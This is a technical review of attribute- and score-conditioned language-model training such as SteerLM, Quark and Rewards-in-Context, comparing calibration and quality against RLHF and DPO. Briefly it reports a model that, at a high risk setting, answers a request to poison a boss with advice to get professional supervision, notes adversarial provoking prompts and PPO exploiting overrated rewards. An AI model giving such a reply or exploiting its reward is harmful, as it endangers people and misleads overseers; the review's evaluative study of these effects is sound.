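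Liu and colleagues recommend limiting users in high-stakes fields to a tested range of risk levels, recording which levels they choose, and adding safety filters and human oversight. One of their examples shows why the range matters. When asked how to make poison to kill a boss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model refused at level 0.2 and suggested talking to the boss or seeking legal advice. At 0.8 it still called the idea illegal, but added that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be supervised by a licensed professional.

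For a downloadable model, conditioning through parameters allows a stronger safeguard than deleting a token. At any fixed $\alpha$, the weighted sum of adjustments is one set of numbers. A developer can choose a cautious $\alpha$, add that sum to the original parameters, and release the result without the five separate adjustments or the network that mixes them. Users could still fine-tune the model to behave badly, but the release would contain no riskier setting for them to restore.

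## How closely outputs follow the requested level

A user who sets humor to 6 expects an answer funnier than one at 3 and less funny than one at 9, and expects the next answer to be equally funny. The response curve shows how well a model meets these expectations. The SteerLM and HelpSteer papers report this curve only briefly.

### Four measures

Let $m(c)$ be the average score of the outputs when level $c$ is requested, and let $t(c)$ be the score that level $c$ is supposed to represent.

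- *Order* is whether $m(c)$ rises each time $c$ rises.
- *Range* is how far the output moves, $m(c_{\max})-m(c_{\min})$.
- *Calibration* is the gap between requested and obtained, the average of $|m(c)-t(c)|$ over all levels.
- *Spread* is $\sigma(c)$, the standard deviation of the scores at one setting.

Spread matters because a user receives one response at a time, not an average. The expected squared miss for a single response is

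$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-t(c))^2\big]=\big(m(c)-t(c)\big)^2+\sigma(c)^2,$$

where $s$ is the response's score. A model that answers a request for 6 with a 3 half the time and a 9 the other half has perfect calibration and misses by three levels every time.

Few studies measure all four. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and spread, but for models steered by ordinary prompts. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a SteerLM-style model as a baseline but didn't vary the requested levels.

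| Test | Order | Range | Calibration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, toxicity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HelpSteer, complexity and verbosity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quark, buckets | Yes | Plot only | No | No |
| Rewards-in-Context, one reward | Yes | Plot only | Plot only | No |
| Ordinary prompting, 2024 | Plot only | Plot only | Yes | Yes |
| SteerLM-style baseline, 2026 | No | With and without steering | No | No |

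### One attribute at a time

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity setting on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behavior. They randomly selected 100 of the conversations with the worst outcomes, gave SteerLM the opening message of each, and scored its replies from 0 to 1 with Perspective API.

| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
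| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

SteerLM's toxicity scores rise with the requested level, but they span only 0.04, and more than half of that range falls between levels 0 and 3. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same prompts, so SteerLM at its most toxic setting was still fairly close to an ordinary polite chatbot. Researchers usually count a text as toxic when it scores above 0.5. NVIDIA advertised SteerLM for uses such as rude game villains, but the range is probably too small for that.

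The average would also rise by the same 0.04 if five of the 100 replies went from 0.06 to 0.87 and the other 95 stayed the same. A setting that occasionally produces abuse is more worrying than one that makes every reply slightly ruder, and readers would need the spread of scores to distinguish the two. The last two steps, of about 0.01 each, may also be partly noise.

Some of the flatness may come from the scorers. SteerLM's own rater wrote the toxicity labels in the training data, while Perspective API measured the results. Suppose two scorers $A$ and $B$ have correlation $\rho$ over the training data, and express both in standard deviations from their averages. If the relation is roughly linear and differences between prompts don't matter,

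$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid A=a]=\rho\,a.$$

A model that followed $A$'s labels perfectly would then move $B$'s score by only $\rho$ standard deviations for each standard deviation requested. With a correlation of 0.5, a request two standard deviations above average would produce text that $B$ scores one standard deviation above average. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the requested level doesn't affect the model's output or that the two scorers measure toxicity differently.

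The humor test used two prompts. When asked to tell a joke, SteerLM told one with humor set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues point out that this could suit a chatbot with a formal persona, but it means the setting worked as an on/off switch on this prompt, and a user who chose 6 out of 9 would reasonably have expected a joke. Responses to the other prompt, about a good way to spend a day, changed more gradually. Settings from 0 to 3 produced a long list of activities, 6 added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed on time, and 9 replaced the list with a lighter answer, "By spending it with you, of course!" Two prompts are too few to establish any of the four measures.

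Wang and colleagues tested complexity and verbosity on the HelpSteer model. As the verbosity setting went up, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters, a factor of 2.7 that any reader would notice. Raising complexity had a much smaller effect. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a text suits, rose from 8.5 to 9.1. The formula is

$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59,$$

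so the whole range of the setting is worth about 1.6 extra words per sentence. HelpSteer's complexity scale, from child to expert, ought to span many grades.

The problem may again be the measure. In the paper's example, the simple answer calls gravity a force that pulls things together, and the complex one mentions mass, energy and the curvature of spacetime. The answers differ mostly in their ideas, which the formula can't measure. The other settings also seem to matter. The HelpSteer model's standard request already sets complexity to its maximum, yet the model's grade level was 8.66 on the benchmark and 9.1 in this test. Some other difference between the two must have changed the grade level nearly as much as the complexity setting did.

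Quark and Rewards-in-Context had an easier test because the same scorer labeled the training data and measured the outputs, so $\rho$ is 1. Lu and colleagues plotted the toxicity of text from each of Quark's five buckets during training. The buckets stayed in the right order throughout, even as all five became less toxic and the meaning of their tokens drifted.

A simplified calculation shows how far the drift could go. Suppose the pool starts with 100 responses and each round adds 100 more, all good enough for the original top fifth. After 16 rounds the pool has 1,700 responses, with 340 in the worst bucket. Only 80 of the 1,700 fall below the original top fifth, so at least 260 of the 340 in the worst bucket would have been in the best bucket at the start. Real samples are less consistently good, but the curves show drift in the same direction.

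A developer could stop the drift by fixing the cutoffs between buckets after the first round. In the same example, the top bucket would then hold 1,620 of the 1,700 responses, and requesting it would no longer push the model to improve. Quark's moving scale drives its search but makes it a poor choice for a user who wants the same middling level from one version of a model to the next.

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) is the easiest of the three to check for calibration, because requested and measured rewards have the same unit. If a user requests 2.0 and the responses average 0.8, the gap is 1.2 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues plotted obtained against desired reward for models trained on a single reward and describe the two as positively correlated. This means that higher requests tend to produce higher rewards, but a correlation does not measure range or calibration. A model whose outputs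 moved only from −0.4 to 0.4 as requests went from −4 to 4 could have a perfect correlation.

Models trained directly to match a requested score differ just as much in how much their outputs change with the request. Across five requested levels, helpfulness rose by 5.6 points on a ten-point scale in Controllable Preference Optimization, but by only 1.3 points on MOSLIM's scale.

### Why some attributes move together

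The formula for two scorers also applies to two attributes. If $A$ is helpfulness and $B$ is correctness, a model prompted only for more helpfulness will also give more correct outputs, by $\rho$ standard deviations of correctness for each standard deviation of helpfulness requested. This is usually welcome, but problems arise when the prompt contains both scores and a user tries to change one while keeping the other fixed.

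The room for that depends on how much $B$ varies among responses with the same $A$. Under the same linear assumption, the standard deviation of $B$ among those responses is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its standard deviation across all responses. The table gives this factor for HelpSteer's human ratings.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Variation left at a fixed level of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
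| Correctness | 0.85 | 52% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 77% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 97% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 97% |

As in the later HelpSteer2 data, correctness is nearly the same setting as helpfulness. The two have a correlation of 0.8525, so correctness alone accounts for 72.7 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that the four attributes together account for 73.0 percent, and they treat this as evidence that the four explain helpfulness well, but the other three add only 0.3 percentage points to what correctness explains.

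Wang and colleagues removed each attribute in turn from the training labels and recorded four measures besides the MT Bench score. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and perplexity, where a lower value is meant to indicate more coherent text.

| Attribute removed | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Grade level | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
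| None | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

They conclude that SteerLM "can effectively use each attribute to condition generation", since removing any of the four attributes worsens the matching measure. For two of them, however, the effect isn't specific. Removing verbosity hurt truthfulness more than removing correctness did, and it hurt perplexity far more than removing coherence did. Only grade level and length suffered most from the removal of their matching attributes, complexity and verbosity. These two attributes are also the least correlated with helpfulness, which is consistent with this pattern. However, retraining without a label is only an indirect test of what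 happens when a user changes it.

RiC had more serious trouble with positively correlated rewards. Yang and colleagues tried two such pairs. One consisted of two versions of the same reward model, trained on very similar data, with a correlation of 0.60 on the conversation dataset. The other was the length and Flesch-Kincaid grade level of Reddit summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Changing the preference weights produced no clear Pareto front for either pair. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the correlation and followed mainly one reward while ignoring the other.

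The correlations don't look high enough to explain this. At 0.60, one reward keeps 80 percent of its standard deviation when the other is fixed, and at 0.35 it keeps 94 percent, so there should have been plenty of examples in which the two rewards differed. Noisy labels can't explain the second pair either, since a formula calculates both scores exactly.

A better explanation may be that one reward was hard to change in these texts without changing the other. Both versions of the reward model are meant to measure what people prefer, so their disagreements are probably mostly errors. To score high on one and low on the other, a response has to exploit a quirk of one version, and a model will struggle to learn that from ordinary examples. In the summarization task, each summary has to be a single sentence, so making it longer adds words per sentence, which directly raises the grade level. A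 writer could offset this with shorter words, but not by adding sentences. In HelpSteer's full-length answers, by contrast, a model can write more without writing harder sentences.

RiC's conversion from weights to rewards makes these requests even harder to meet. Full weight on one reward produces a request for 4.0 on that reward and −4.0 on the other, a difference of 8. Among 160,000 responses with normally distributed rewards, the largest difference would be about 6 if the rewards were uncorrelated and about 4 if their correlation were 0.60, so a stronger correlation puts the request further outside the data. If the model follows only the first reward, a user who puts full weight on the second is in effect requesting −4.0 on the first. Because the rewards are positively correlated, the response will tend to score badly on both.

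The lack of a Pareto front isn't a failure when two rewards mostly agree, because the response that is best for one is then nearly best for the other. A good model would give much the same high-scoring response whatever the weights. RiC's results instead rose and fell with one reward, so some users would get responses that are worse by both rewards.

A simple test would hold one requested score fixed, vary the other, and measure both attributes. The change in the intended attribute is the range, and any change in the other is a side effect. Wang and colleagues report grade level for the complexity setting and length for the verbosity setting. Also reporting length for the complexity setting and grade level for the verbosity setting would show, for example, whether asking for simpler language makes the answer shorter.

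### Combinations that the data lack

HelpSteer's five attributes have five levels each, which allows 3,125 combinations. Its 37,120 responses would give about 12 examples of each if they were evenly distributed, but many combinations are empty because the attributes are correlated. The averages and correlations in the ratings indicate roughly which ones. Among responses with a correctness of 0, the expected helpfulness is about 0.4, and a helpfulness of 4 is seven standard deviations higher. Among responses with a verbosity of 0, the expected helpfulness is about 2.4, and a 4 is only 1.7 standard deviations higher. A brief, helpful answer is therefore a reasonable request, but the data contain practically no helpful answers that get everything wrong. This gap matters little to users because few would want such an answer.

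Other gaps are harder to dismiss. For example, a request for expert language produced text at a ninth-grade level, possibly because the training data contains few extreme scores. The standard request for the HelpSteer model sets complexity and verbosity to 4, along with the other attributes that describe a good answer. Human ratings average 1.4 for complexity and 1.5 for verbosity, so even these default values are about 3.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above average. The model that rated the training text makes extreme scores rarer still, because a model that predicts a quantity under uncertainty tends to stay near the average.

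In principle a model could meet a request it has never seen. If each score depends only on the prompt and the response, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x,r_1,r_2)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,p(r_1\mid x,y)\,p(r_2\mid x,y).$$

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require a model to learn separately what makes text funny and what makes it harmless. A model that had done so could combine the two factors to find responses that are both. But fine-tuning only trains the model to predict responses for the combinations of scores that occur in the data, and any rule that fits those combinations is enough, including "follow humor and ignore the rest when humor is high". SteerLM's answer about spending the day "with you" looks like an example of this, if quality and helpfulness were set to their usual 9.

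Generalizing to new combinations of attributes is harder than interpolating between levels of a single attribute, which worked fairly well for the held-out risk levels. Between two trained levels of one attribute, the model can blend behavior it has seen at each. For a new combination, it may have seen each value only alongside other values that affect the text differently. RiC's online stage adds examples of rare combinations, but these are only as good as what the model can already produce.

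### What prompting achieved in 2024

Any instruction-following model can take a request such as "be slightly angry" without special training, so score conditioning ought to match the requested level more closely than prompting does. Zhou and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the error measures they used are still useful.

One study used ten levels, from 0 to 9, for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with 300 questions for each. It measured conciseness by word count. For the others, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and picked the more intense one, and the Elo system from chess turned these choices into ratings. A difference of 100 points means that the higher-rated text should be picked as more intense 64 percent of the time. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" was rated around 860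 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" around 2,134. Human choices closely matched the percentages predicted by the ratings.

To measure calibration, Zhou and colleagues drew a straight line from the lowest rating they wanted to the highest and averaged the distance from that line over the ten levels. To measure spread, they averaged the standard deviations across the levels. They also checked whether responses still answered the question, because a model can easily sound furious if it ignores the question.

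The simplest prompts used the same ten adverbs for every attribute, from "extremely not" to "extremely". The researchers then tried 20 candidate phrases per attribute on separate questions and picked the set that gave the best control. The table shows GPT-4's results, which appear to be measured in levels on the ten-level scale.

| Attribute | Calibration error, fixed adverbs | Calibration error, chosen phrases | Spread, fixed adverbs | Spread, chosen phrases |
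|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Happiness | 1.76 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Formality | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Understandability | 2.01 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Conciseness | 7.17 | 0.79 | 3.81 | 3.41 |

Choosing better phrases cut the average calibration error by 77 percent but the average spread by only 13 percent. The difference makes sense because changing the request can correct a consistent error. If a request for 7 reliably produces a 5, software can send a 7 whenever the user wants a 5. The same adjustment would work for SteerLM, where a developer who wanted toxicity halfway between the extremes would request about 3 instead of 4.5. Adjusting requests can't extend the range of outputs, though, or make responses to the same request more alike.

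The correction also has to be repeated for each model. "Highly inappropriate" worked best for getting a formality of 3 from GPT-4, while Llama 2 70B apparently needed a word for neutral. Using phrases chosen on the other models raised GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.63 to 1.46. A developer who retrains a score-conditioned model should therefore measure its response curve again before reusing an old correction.

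A spread of about one level limits how many settings are worth offering. If GPT-4's anger scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.03, a response at one level is angrier than a response one level below about 75 percent of the time, and angrier than a response two levels below 91 percent of the time. A user could therefore tell apart only about five of ten settings, even though the average curve looks smooth.

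Zhou and colleagues' Llama 2 results show no trend with model size, although they suggest that larger models may be worse at this kind of control. When they prompted with chosen phrases, the
calibration error averaged over the five attributes was 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.04 for 13 billion and 0.96 for 70 billion. They also tried adding a vector, scaled by a real number, to a model's internal activations. On the two smaller Llama models, this gave larger errors than prompting, at 1.72 and 1.37, so a continuous input doesn't by itself ensure good calibration.

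### A SteerLM-style baseline in 2026

Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its steering signals through a separate encoder instead of the prompt. One of their baselines uses SteerLM's format on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained Pythia first on ordinary conversations, then on about 353,000 replies that GPT-4.1-mini had written around a concept such as electrical circuits. Each prompt listed up to four attributes from a vocabulary of 844, each with a level from 0 to 10.

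At test time, the model had to include each of 100 new concepts in its answers to ten unrelated questions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency.

| Model and form of request | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia without the steered replies, request in plain words | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia with the steered replies, SteerLM-style list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
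| Pythia with the steered replies, request in plain words | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Mancelle-3B, separate encoder | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

Without steering, Pythia's concept score was about 0.27, so the attribute list had a large effect, and it reduced fluency only modestly. The size of that reduction is hard to measure precisely, because people who rated 150 of the study's outputs agreed with the judge's fluency score only 42 percent of the time. They gave an average of 1.5 to texts that the judge had given a 1.

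Plain words worked better than the list after nearly the same training, but the plain request named the concept, while the list gave the four closest attributes in the vocabulary, which may have been only loosely related to it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that numbers steer worse than words. At test time, each level reflected how well an attribute's description matched the concept, whereas a SteerLM level sets how strongly the reply should express the attribute. The baseline was also less robust than Mancelle-3B to adversarial text in the prompt that worked against the steering.

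Castillo and colleagues varied the strength of Mancelle-3B's own signal from 0 to 6. The concept score was 0.27 at 0, 0.29 at 2, 0.37 at 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Most of the increase came above 4, which is nearly the opposite of SteerLM's toxicity curve, which rose fastest at the start. A user who set the strength to 3, the halfway point, would get only about a tenth of the full effect.

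## Whether conditioning does as well as reinforcement learning

Many developers want only the best answers a model can give, so they will always request the top score. Proponents say that conditioning on that score matches the quality of reinforcement learning and costs less. Critics say that a model trained by imitation can only reproduce what is in its data, whereas reinforcement learning can find better answers.

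Reinforcement learning has a milder form of the same limit. With a KL penalty, its optimal policy is also a reweighting of the original model, and PPO can't reinforce a good answer until the model writes one. But PPO keeps sampling new responses throughout training, while plain conditioning uses a fixed set. Quark also samples during training, so comparing Quark with PPO tests something different from comparing SteerLM with PPO.

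### Coverage and luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how far a conditioned agent can fall short of its request even with unlimited data. Suppose the agent acts for $H$ steps, collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and receives a request for a total of $f$, which it lowers as rewards come in. Let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded attempts that reached $f$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance, at any step, that an action has something other than its usual outcome. The agent's average total $J$ then satisfies

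$$f-J\le\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2.$$

The condition on $\alpha$ is *coverage*, meaning that the requested total must occur in the data. The condition on $\epsilon$ is needed because, when outcomes vary, some attempts reach a high total by luck, and the agent imitates those as faithfully as the skilled ones. Lucky attempts can make up a larger share of the examples when the requested total is rare, which is why $\epsilon$ is divided by $\alpha$.

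A text response counts as one step, and a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the bound. With enough data, a model could then learn to produce responses with any score that occurs for a given prompt. Luck matters when the same text can get different scores, as it can from human raters.

An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues carries over to ratings. Suppose a model writes a good answer 10 percent of the time, and raters approve of it 90 percent of the time. The rest of the time it writes a poor answer, which raters approve of 10 percent of the time. The two kinds are equally common among approved answers, so a model conditioned on approval gives each half the time and earns 50 percent approval. Always giving the good answer would earn 90 percent. Conditioning on the only other label, disapproval, does not help.

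A second round on fresh samples raises approval to 82 percent. But further rounds make the results worse if a risky answer occasionally gets a score that a reliable one never gets, because each round then shifts the model further toward the risky answer. A reward model that predicts the average rating avoids this problem because it gives the risky answer a low score. The reward model also makes errors, and PPO will exploit an overrated answer just as conditioning will imitate it.

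Coverage is therefore the condition that matters more for text. For a single step, the second theorem in the paper bounds the reward lost through imperfect training by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the distribution the model should have learned and the one it did learn, and $\alpha$ is the coverage on the worst-covered prompt. With $L=0.0002$, the possible loss is 0.1 for a score that a fifth of responses reach. For a score that one response in 100 reaches, the formula gives 2, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors on long responses are probably much larger than 0.0002 nats, so the formula is more useful for showing how rarity hurts than for predicting results. In the version that accounts for the amount of data, a score half as common needs 16 times as many examples for the same guarantee, though Brandfonbrener and colleagues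 aren't sure that the true requirement is so steep.

When a policy is conditioned on several returns, the training data must cover the requested combination of returns, because the formula for the conditioned policy in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides by their joint density.

Sampling new responses during training gives the model more high-scoring examples to learn from. If one response in 100 scores a 9, and a half-trained model produces a 9 one time in ten when asked for one, the new samples contain ten times as many 9s. Quark also redraws its buckets so that the top one always holds a fifth of the pool. Neither approach helps with a prompt on which the model never produces a good answer, and PPO doesn't either, because it has no good answer to reinforce.

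Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested coverage with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal in the middle of a plane. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recorded paths had a positive total reward, and the conditioned agents never achieved a positive total. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the conditioned agents did well, though not as well as the best reinforcement learning method.

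Reinforcement learning also did better on most of the standard robotics datasets tested. Conditioning did better on a set of 25 human demonstrations, but this advantage disappeared on a related set of 5,000. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from *stitching*, which means combining the good parts of different recorded attempts. Conditioning on an attempt's total reward generally can't do this. Long conversations might require stitching, although a single text response doesn't.

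### SteerLM against RLHF and DPO

The HelpSteer paper compares SteerLM with reinforcement learning on Llama 2 70B. Wang and colleagues trained all the models discussed below from the same base model, using Open Assistant conversations for the supervised stage.

| Training | Source of ratings or preferences | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
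| SteerLM, four attributes | Open Assistant | 6.90 | 0.539 | 825 |
| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 |
| PPO | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| SteerLM, nine attributes | Open Assistant and HelpSteer | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |

The full SteerLM model beat PPO by 0.33 points with a fifth of the compute. Twelve volunteers ranked answers to 80 prompts, with three people per prompt, and preferred SteerLM to PPO in 62.9 percent of comparisons. They also preferred SteerLM to Meta's Llama 2 Chat 57.5 percent of the time, although Meta had used 1.4 million private comparisons to train Llama 2 Chat.

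However, PPO's reward model was trained only on HH-RLHF, while SteerLM's rater was trained on HelpSteer's 37,000 new ratings. The result may therefore reflect the ratings more than the training method. The two rows that use Open Assistant alone are the closest match in data. In those rows, DPO leads by 0.08 points on MT Bench, with answers of almost the same length, and SteerLM leads on TruthfulQA. The match is still imperfect because the rater behind the four-attribute model had probably been trained on HelpSteer.

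In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues used the same reward model for PPO, SteerLM and the second stage of DPO, which makes the comparison fairer. All the models started from Llama 3 70B and used about 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations for supervised training. The paper also uses two more benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists mostly of simple requests and corrects for answer length, while more than half of Arena Hard is coding problems that require a lot of knowledge.

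| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, two stages | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT Bench, PPO on AlpacaEval, and DPO on the other two. Most of the gaps are small compared with the noise. AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.4 points, and Arena Hard's 95 percent intervals extend about 2.4 points either way. On MT Bench, if the gap between two models had a standard deviation of one point across questions, its standard error would be about 0.11, so PPO and plain SteerLM are tied.

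PPO's drop on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions. SteerLM and SteerLM 2.0 also did worse than ordinary SFT on every benchmark except MT Bench, which Wang and colleagues had used to choose among saved versions of the models. They also chose SteerLM's complexity and verbosity settings based on the quality of the resulting answers.

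Tuning doesn't seem to have favored SteerLM 2.0. Wang and colleagues searched over five learning rates and five KL penalties for PPO, but they list no such search for SteerLM 2.0. However, SteerLM 2.0 used far more sampled responses. PPO trained for 64 steps on 128 responses each, or about 8,200 in total, while SteerLM 2.0 used ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of two rounds, or 400,000. This difference alone could explain SteerLM 2.0's lead over PPO.

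Wang and colleagues attribute SteerLM's success on MT Bench to comparing ten similar responses to the same prompt, which teaches the model to meet several requirements at once. Only SteerLM 2.0 makes this comparison, so the comparison can explain the last 0.11 points but not plain SteerLM's score.

The effect of the training data fits the critics' argument better. When Wang and colleagues used Open Assistant's conversations, which varied in quality, SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. It raised the score by only 0.21 on the synthetic conversations, which were mostly good already. Requesting a high score helps a model avoid the bad answers in its data, so it helps less when the data contains few of them.

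### Written feedback in place of scores

Abadal Lloret and colleagues developed ALT, which keeps Quark's loop but replaces the reward tokens with phrases such as "very toxic" and "nontoxic". The chance of a toxic output in 25 continuations was 0.004 for ALT and 0.018 for Quark, both scored with the same version of Perspective API.

The ALT paper also reports 62 percent less toxicity than PPO, measured by the most toxic of the 25 continuations, but the two scores come from different versions of the API. PPO's score of 0.218 comes from the 2022 Quark paper, and ALT's 0.082 comes from the later version. Rescoring with that version lowered Quark's own score from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell by the same proportion, ALT's would be about 50 percent lower than PPO's, which is still a large difference.

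The results on Reddit summaries are more interesting because GPT-4 had preferred PPO to Quark there.

| Method | Average reward | Chosen over PPO by GPT-4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | | 68 |
| Quark, altered version | 3.52 | 36% | 49 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46 |

Replacing the tokens with words hardly changed the reward, but GPT-4 then rated ALT's summaries as good as PPO's, even though PPO's were longer. Another group had trained the PPO model and made it public, so Abadal Lloret and colleagues could not have weakened it by tuning it poorly.

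ALT reportedly matched PPO with about 20 percent of the training samples, counting each prompt as one sample. But it drew 96 summaries for each of its 19,000 prompts, about 1.8 million in total, and generating and scoring them was most of the work. Using fewer prompts helps when prompts are scarce, but the training still takes a lot of computation.

ALT's developers compared it with their own version of SteerLM on conversations. GPT-3.5 sorted the responses of a 2.8-billion-parameter model into four categories. ALT's prompts then used phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful", while the SteerLM version used strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. ALT steadily produced more responses in the best category. The SteerLM version produced no more of these than the starting model, and it became less harmful partly by refusing to answer or changing the subject.

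The SteerLM version's text also drifted far from the original model's, as measured by perplexity. High perplexity isn't always a bad sign, since the human-preferred responses in the dataset scored about 190. But one of the SteerLM version's replies, to a question about a prank with a shampoo bottle, contained repeated claims that the user's sister was not a living person.

NVIDIA's SteerLM used at most one round of the model's own outputs. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained for 20 such rounds without a KL penalty, so errors could build up. ALT went through the same rounds without drifting, which suggests that the phrases helped. The failure is therefore evidence against using number strings in this loop, but only weak evidence about SteerLM as NVIDIA designed it.

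Conditioning on free-form feedback, in which GPT-3.5 wrote its own short comment on each summary, gave an average reward of 2.82, slightly below the starting model's 2.89. Abadal Lloret and colleagues attribute this to contradictory comments, which are a form of noise in the labels. Poor coverage may also contribute, because few comments occur often enough for the model to learn what kind of summary goes with each.

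### Score prompts as someone else's baseline

In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind Rewards-in-Context, trained a second model to rewrite a first model's answers and used score prompts as a baseline. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with reference answers on three objectives for HH-RLHF and four for UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 ratings. The first row below is their method's final scores minus its reported gains.

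| Training of Llama 2 Chat 7B | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Score prompts | 72.7% | 31.5% |
| Score prompts, then preference training | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| MetaAligner with 7 billion parameters | 80.8% | 49.8% |

Score prompts did clearly worse than MetaAligner, which took about as long to train but has to generate every answer a second time. They still matched or beat RLHF, and that result is stronger than it looks because the prompts specified the top value for every objective at once. For HH-RLHF, these were the highest harmlessness, helpfulness and humor scores anywhere in the dataset, and probably no single example had all three. The description of the baseline also doesn't mention an online stage like the one in Rewards-in-Context.

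But the RLHF model was a weak baseline. Its win rate for helpfulness was 51.2 percent, down from 55.0 percent before any training. Yang and colleagues suggest that equal weights were a poor choice, and a better-tuned run might have closed the gap.

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) included Korbak and colleagues' two-token method among the baselines in *Unified Preference Optimization*. They used models that another group had already trained and tuned. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to the ones marked as preferred in the dataset.

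| Training | Average over five models | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29.4% | 41.4% |
| Two tokens | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Offline PPO | 31.7% | 47.3% |
| DPO | 22.4% | 36.1% |

Offline PPO, like the two-token method, learns from existing responses instead of sampling new ones, so neither could search for better answers. Offline PPO scored higher, but its lead isn't certain because the margins of error are 1.8 points for the averages and about 4.3 for Llama 13B. DPO did badly mainly because the smaller models produced rambling responses.

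The two tokens added almost nothing to SFT. Korbak and colleagues had already found that such tokens work much better when present from the start of pretraining. Having only two labels also limits how much conditioning can change the model's outputs. If half the responses are labeled "good", conditioning on that label shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

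Conditioning on safety scores can have an even smaller effect. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses in this training data were unsafe, so conditioning on a perfect safety score would keep at least 95 percent of the responses and move the model by about 0.05 nats. Badrinath and colleagues didn't train the two-token model on safety scores, and they left both SteerLM and DPO with reward-augmented data out of their main tables because of the compute needed for sampling. SteerLM needs new samples only in its optional last step, so they could have included it without much extra compute.

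### Who ran the comparison

Teams that run these comparisons often find that their own method wins. SteerLM beat PPO in NVIDIA's first comparison, and Rewards-in-Context beat multi-objective RLHF in its own paper. In 2025 and 2026, MOSLIM and MAESTRO reported that their reinforcement learning methods did better than Rewards-in-Context. Groups with less at stake got closer results. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found Rewards-in-Context about level with multi-objective RLHF, and the comparison of offline PPO with two tokens was nearly a tie.

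GPT-4's bias toward long answers explains some of the disagreement. It probably helped SteerLM against PPO in the first HelpSteer comparison and PPO against Quark on summaries. When lengths were similar, the methods scored almost the same. DPO led SteerLM by 0.08 points when both used Open Assistant's data, and SteerLM led PPO by 0.04 in HelpSteer2. Length can't explain every result, since ALT tied with PPO even though ALT's summaries were a third shorter.

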